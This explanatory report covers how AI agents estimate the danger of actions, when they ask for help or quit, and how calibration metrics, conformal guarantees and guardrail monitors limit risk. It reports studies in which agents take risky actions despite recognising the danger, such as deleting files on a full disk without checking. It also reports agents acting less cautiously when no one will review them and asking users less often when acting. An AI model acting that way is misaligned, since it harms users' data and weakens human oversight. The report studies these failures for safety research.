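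An agent can also fail to notice what has changed. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agents learned to run to the end. Asking for help consistently improved their results when the coin was elsewhere. But when the decision to ask was based on an agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made a mistake. The internal state didn't seem to represent the coin, so moving the coin didn't make the situation look unfamiliar.

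Language models often fail to ask for help even when they can. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured essential details in 300 programming and database tasks and gave the models a tool for asking about them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks when it had all the details, but 39% when it had to notice the gaps and ask. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86% to 5%. Newer models have since replaced both, and the tasks involved missing information rather than danger. Training helped a smaller model ask better questions and solve more tasks, including in the domain it hadn't trained on.

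Models may also be less cautious in practice than their judgments suggest. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models the same 48 scenarios in two forms. In one, they judged whether a proposed action should go ahead, and in the other, they carried out the task with simulated tools. Every model asked the user less often when acting. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite showed the largest drop, from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two forms differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear.

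When left to their own judgment, the models chose to go ahead 17 to 63 percentage points less often if an action was irreversible. The three models that Pochampally tested with explicit written rules followed them almost perfectly. A designer might therefore do better to give the agent a fixed rule, such as "ask before running any command that the mentor has never run", than to leave the decision to its judgment.

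Explicit instructions also help agents to abstain. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on 144 risky tasks with simulated tools. Telling the models that they could quit raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling them that they must quit if they couldn't rule out negative consequences raised it by 0.40 and reduced helpfulness by only 0.03. Under this second instruction, Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks and its safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2. Llama 3.1 8B never quit. Another language model assigned the scores. Most models started with a helpfulness score of only about 1 out of 3, so helpfulness had little room to fall.

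An agent could instead decide when to ask by estimating its own chance of success. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a weaker model updates this estimate as it works and hands over to a stronger one when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. The bound on its regret depends on how accurate the estimates are, so an overconfident agent may keep working when it should ask for help.

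## Can an agent's danger estimates be trusted?

An agent that has to decide whether to run a command or ask for help needs some rating of the danger. The usual way to check such ratings is to measure their *calibration*: of the actions that the agent rates 2% dangerous, about 2% should cause harm. Researchers sort the ratings into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare each bin's average rating with the share of its actions that did harm. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of actions in each bin:

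ECE = sum over all bins of (share of actions in the bin) × |share that did harm − average rating|

### Why rare harm hardly affects the score

Suppose an agent runs 10,000 commands. It gives 9,900 of them a 0.1% chance of doing harm, and ten of these do harm, about as many as expected. It gives the other 100 a 1% chance, and 50 of these do harm. The agent's estimates for those 100 commands are fifty times too low, but its expected calibration error (ECE) is only 0.49 percentage points because the other 99% of its estimates are accurate.

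When harm is rare, most ratings fall into the same bin. *TCE* (2023) points out that the expected calibration error (ECE) then does little more than compare the average rating with the overall rate of harm. Suppose half of all commands do harm in 4% of runs and the other half never do. An agent that rates the harmful commands at zero and the harmless ones at 4% has the two groups backwards, but with ten equal-width bins its ECE is zero, because the average rating and the overall rate of harm are both 2%.

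*Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) proves that a tiny expected calibration error (ECE) is compatible with any degree of overconfidence. Its alternative measure divides 1 by the agent's estimated probability of harm for each action that did harm, adds up the results and divides the sum by the total number of actions. Accurate estimates give about 1. Suppose an agent estimates a one-in-a-million chance of harm for each of 1,000 runs, and one run does harm. The ECE is only 0.1 percentage points, but the new measure is 1,000, because the estimates imply one harm in 1,000 times as many runs. However, the measure is always zero when no harm has occurred, so it can't detect overconfidence in that case.

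Another common measure, the *Brier score*, is the average squared difference between the rating and the outcome, where harm counts as 1 and no harm as 0. If a command's harm probability is 0.1% and the agent rates it at 0.001%, the error worsens the expected score by (0.001 − 0.00001)², or about one in a million. The Brier score therefore barely penalizes a rating that is a hundred times too low, unlike the scoring rules for very small probabilities described earlier.

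A better score can't replace missing data, though. To support a rating of 0.1% with 95% confidence, the agent needs about 3,000 harmless trials of commands with that rating, and a rating of 0.001% takes about 300,000. Those trials support the rating only for the group as a whole, so if command C wasn't among them, someone still has to justify putting it in that group.

Language models can give useful estimates when the quantities are large. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had models play panels of five experts and estimate how often various AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks. Each panel saw other results from the same benchmark but not the one it had to estimate. Across five models and three benchmarks, the average error was 4 to 11 percentage points, while guessing the average of the other agents gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The panels' plausible ranges contained the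 true figure only 39% to 80% of the time.

An error of 4 percentage points matters little when estimating a success rate of 40%, but it is 40 times as large as a harm probability of 0.1%. On one benchmark, the frontier models' estimates were least accurate for an agent that did better than any agent the panel had seen. Estimating the danger of an untried command can also require extrapolating beyond what has been observed.

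### Correcting the ratings

If an agent's ratings are consistently too high or too low, a designer can correct them with a *calibration set*, a collection of cases with known outcomes that the agent didn't learn from. *Platt scaling*, introduced by John Platt in 1999, converts a raw score *s* into a probability with an S-shaped curve:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(*As* + *B*))

The designer chooses *A* and *B* to fit the calibration set. With *A* = −4 and *B* = 6, a raw score of 0.5 becomes 1.8% and a score of 1 becomes 12%. If the true relationship has a different shape, the corrected ratings can stay wrong even with unlimited data. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) gives an example.

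*Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher raw rating should never get a lower corrected one. Where the data break this rule, it merges neighbouring groups:

| Raw rating | Cases | Harms | Observed rate | Corrected rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 100 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 100 | 3 | 3% | 2% |
| 5% | 100 | 1 | 1% | 2% |
| 20% | 100 | 10 | 10% | 10% |

Martin-Maroto and colleagues applied their measure to 15 real data sets and found that ratings can be dangerously overconfident even after a standard correction. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) warns that the correction's flexibility can lead to overfitting when the calibration set is small. A corrected rating of exactly zero is the most dangerous result here, because 100 harmless cases rule out only rates above 3%.

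Both methods need examples of harm. The maintenance agent has none, so isotonic regression would correct all its ratings to zero, including the one for C. *Calibration Strategies for Robust Causal Estimation* (2025) describes a safeguard that Platt recommended against this, which is to let no probability fall below 1/(*N* + 2), where *N* is the number of harmless cases. With 310 harmless runs, every command would then get a rating of 0.32%. This is Laplace's rule of succession again, but now harmless runs of A and B lower the rating for C.

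### What conformal risk control guarantees

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, leave the ratings as they are and adjust how cautiously the agent acts on them. Suppose a guardrail blocks every command rated above some cut-off. Lowering the cut-off can only reduce the number of harmful commands that get through. With *n* calibration cases, the designer picks the highest cut-off for which

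(harmful commands let through + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

where α is the rate of harm that the designer will accept. With 999 cases and a limit of 1%, the guardrail may let through nine harmful commands. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next command does harm.

The proof holds even if the ratings are poor, but the guardrail then has to block more commands. The proof does require the new case to be *exchangeable* with the calibration cases, meaning that it is equally likely to be any one of the *n* + 1 cases. If none of the calibration cases did harm, the lowest limit the method can guarantee is 1/(*n* + 1), which is 0.33% for A, 9.1% for B and 100% for C.

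A command's harm probability can be higher than these figures. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee is an average over new cases and over all the calibration sets that the designer might have drawn. Suppose a command has a harm probability of 1%, and many agents each test it 300 times and run it again only if they saw no harm. Only 5% of the agents run it again. Each of them faces a 1% risk, which is above the guaranteed 0.33%, but the extra run causes harm for only 0.05% of all the agents.

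In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of a growth that a program could miss in gut images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the program missed 9.9% on average, but the standard deviation was 1.1 points, so many splits exceeded the limit.

The guarantee is also an average over different commands. A limit of 1% can hold even if C always wipes the server, as long as C makes up no more than 1% of cases and the other commands do no harm. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) warns that whole groups, such as some kinds of patient, may get inaccurate predictions even when the average guarantee holds. It explains that no useful method can give a guarantee for each particular case without further assumptions. If the calibration set contains no examples of C, even the average guarantee doesn't cover a switch to C.

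Conformal risk control also assumes that more caution never causes more harm, which is false if leaving a fault alone can destroy data. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this assumption, the risk can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever limit the designer chose. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantee to such cases if the algorithm is stable enough, which roughly means that one more data point would hardly change the result.

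### Monitors that rate an agent's plans

*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks an agent's plan before any tool runs. The monitor applies nine fixed rules, including ones about permissions and irreversible steps, and searches the plan for passwords and sensitive files. It also calculates a risk score from nine features, such as the number of steps and whether any step deletes something. The researchers corrected this score with Platt scaling on 60 plans. On 128 invented test plans, 103 of them unsafe, the correction reduced the ECE from 8.5 to 1.3 percentage points and the Brier score from 0.051 to 0.041.

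However, the monitor let through six of the 103 unsafe plans with or without the score. The score mainly helped the monitor decide whether to block a plan outright or ask the user first. It raised the share of plans that got the right response from 37% to 64%.

A score that is well calibrated on the test plans could also be far off elsewhere, because 80% of those plans were unsafe. Suppose the score is perfectly calibrated on them, but only one plan in 1,000 is unsafe in real use. If safe and unsafe plans each look as they did in the test, only about 2% of the plans rated 99% dangerous will be unsafe.

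*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a conformal method to decide when a guardrail should stop an agent. The guardrail scores the danger of each action given everything the agent has done so far. The researchers took the highest score from each of a set of safe runs and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of safe runs would exceed it. This limits false alarms but does not guarantee a limit on missed harm.

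Even the false-alarm rate didn't carry over to other kinds of task. The guardrail interrupted 3.7% of safe runs on the benchmark used to calibrate it, but 29.4% on another. In a live test with an agent built on GPT-5.1, 35 of 48 dangerous cases ended safely with the guardrail, compared with nine without a guardrail. The agent completed 47 of 52 harmless tasks with the guardrail and 49 without.

### Recognising danger is not the same as acting on it

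An agent may recognise that an action is dangerous without being able to say how dangerous, and may take it anyway. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested recognition and action separately, using 328 cases in which an agent had done something risky with simulated tools. In one case, an agent with a nearly full disk deleted files without checking whether they were important.

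Models classified such cases as risky more than 98% of the time when given a short description. When given the full record of the agent's actions, they did so between 60% and 88% of the time, depending on the model. When the researchers put the models in the agent's place just before the risky step, the models acted safely only 5% to 26% of the time.

The 98% is weak evidence that the models can tell risky actions from safe ones, because a model that answered "yes" to every case would have scored 100%. The low rates of safe action come from cases chosen because agents had already gone wrong in them, so they are a poor guide to how often agents act safely in ordinary work. Most of the models were from 2024.

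One possible remedy for the gap between recognising danger and acting on it is to have a second copy of the same model review a short description of each proposed action. When Tang and colleagues tried this, the average rate of safe action across eight models rose from 14% to 69%.

Newer models show a similar gap. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models records of agents at work, cut off just before a critical decision, and asked for the next thought and action. The 1,249 test items were made by varying 157 original records. In some items, the agent could safely do what the user asked, while in others it could avoid harm only by stopping, asking or proposing something else. Frontier models acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of the items with a safe way to comply and in 27% to 40% of those without one. General open-weight models acted unsafely in 12% to 22% of the items with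 a safe way to comply and in 58% to 83% of the rest.

Models that described the danger in their reasoning generally acted more safely, but not always. Even when Llama 3.1 8B spelled out the possible consequences, about half of its actions were unsafe. Some models also relied on someone else to catch mistakes. When Shang and colleagues removed the chance to review an action before it took effect, 45 of 86 previously safe responses became unsafe. The models should have been more cautious when nobody would check their actions.

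In their study of selective quitting, Bonagiri and colleagues didn't ask models for a probability. Nobody can check the calibration of a decision to quit, because it doesn't reveal the model's estimate of the danger. With the stricter instruction to quit, GPT-5 was almost as safe as Claude 4 Sonnet but quit only 12% of the tasks, about a sixth as many as Claude did. The tasks were designed to contain risks, so the quit rates don't show how often the models would abandon harmless work.

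The size of each test set limits what even a perfect result could have shown. The table applies the zero-failure bound to all five studies.

| Study | Test cases | 95% bound if there had been no failures | Actual result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hossain and colleagues | 103 unsafe plans | 2.9% | 6 let through |
| Lin and colleagues, live test | 48 dangerous cases | 6.1% | 13 ended unsafely |
| Tang and colleagues | 328 risky cases | 0.9% | 74% to 95% unsafe, by model |
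| Shang and colleagues | 1,249 items | 0.24% | 17% to 52% unsafe, by model |
| Bonagiri and colleagues | 144 tasks | 2.1% | Safety scores only |

None of these tests could have shown that a failure rate was as low as 0.1%. The bound for Shang and colleagues is also too low, because variations on the same record tend to have similar results. If each record counts only once, the bound rises to 1.9%. Language models also judged the results. Their majority verdict matched the human verdict on 79% of a sample of 84 actions, though the researchers had deliberately included disputed cases.

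An agent's probability of causing harm depends on both how often it attempts unsafe actions and how often the monitor misses them. If one run in 39 contains an unsafe action, as in the audit by Rahman and colleagues, and a monitor misses at most 2.9% of these, unsafe actions will get through in at most about 0.07% of runs. Testing a monitor on 103 dangerous plans can therefore reveal more than watching an agent for 103 ordinary runs, but only if the test plans resemble the agent's real mistakes.

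### From an estimate to a choice

The standard rule for decisions under uncertainty is to act when

harm probability × loss from harm < expected gain

Suppose A has failed to fix the server's fault, so the agent must choose between running B and leaving the fault alone, which for now carries no risk. A repair is worth $1,000 and B fixes 30% of faults, so the expected gain is $300. If harm would cost $2,000, the agent should run B as long as the probability that B causes harm is below 15%.

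| Estimate of B's harm probability | Value | Expected loss | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean, with Laplace's prior | 8.3% | $167 | Run B |
| 95% upper bound | 25.9% | $518 | Leave the fault alone |

The two estimates lead to opposite decisions whenever harm would cost between about $1,160 and $3,600. For a single run, the mean is the right estimate to use in the rule, because multiplying the probability of harm by the loss gives an average loss. Using the bound instead has almost the same effect as tripling the loss, since the bound is roughly 3/*n* and Laplace's mean is roughly 1/*n*. If a designer wants more caution because the harm is worse than its assigned dollar value reflects, it is clearer to raise that value. The bound makes more sense when nobody can defend a prior, but Winkler, Smith and Fryback's warning applies if leaving the fault alone is also dangerous.

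The rule also shows how accurate an estimate has to be. With a threshold of 15%, an estimate of 8% that might be off by 5 points is good enough. If harm would destroy data worth $1 million, the threshold falls to 0.03%, and a 5-point error makes the estimate useless. The agent would need about 3,300 harmless runs of B to bring the mean below this threshold, or 10,000 to bring the upper bound below it. If the loss is a catastrophe that can't be measured in money, the rule doesn't apply, and the agent needs a limit on the total risk over its lifetime.

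The agent can often do better by testing the command first. Suppose B is either always harmful or always harmless on this server, and the agent can run it on a copy of the server for $20. Without a test, running B is worth $300 − $167 = $133 on average. With a test that always reveals the harm, the agent runs B on the real server 91.7% of the time and never does damage, so the average rises to $255 after paying for the test. The test is still worth its cost if it detects a harmful B only 15% of the time.

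The test has to be much better to justify running C. With a harm probability of 50% and the same expected gain, C fails the rule by a wide margin. A perfect test would make C worth $130 on average, but the agent breaks even only if the test reveals about 85% of the harm. If the agent has records of similar commands that lower its estimate of C's harm probability to 0.5%, as in an earlier example, the expected loss is $10, so a $20 test isn't worth buying.

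These calculations assume that the outcome depends on something the copy shares with the real server, not on chance. The test must also be reversible. A command that sends emails, for example, will send them even when run on a copy. Shang and colleagues found that, in the items with no safe way to comply, many of the frontier models' unsafe actions were attempts to gather information.

A tool can also behave well in a test and badly afterwards. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,970 test episodes built around tools that can seem normal while an agent tries them out, then do harm only when the final command meets a hidden condition. An agent that tests B with slightly different settings from those it will use on the real server could miss an accidental fault in the same way.
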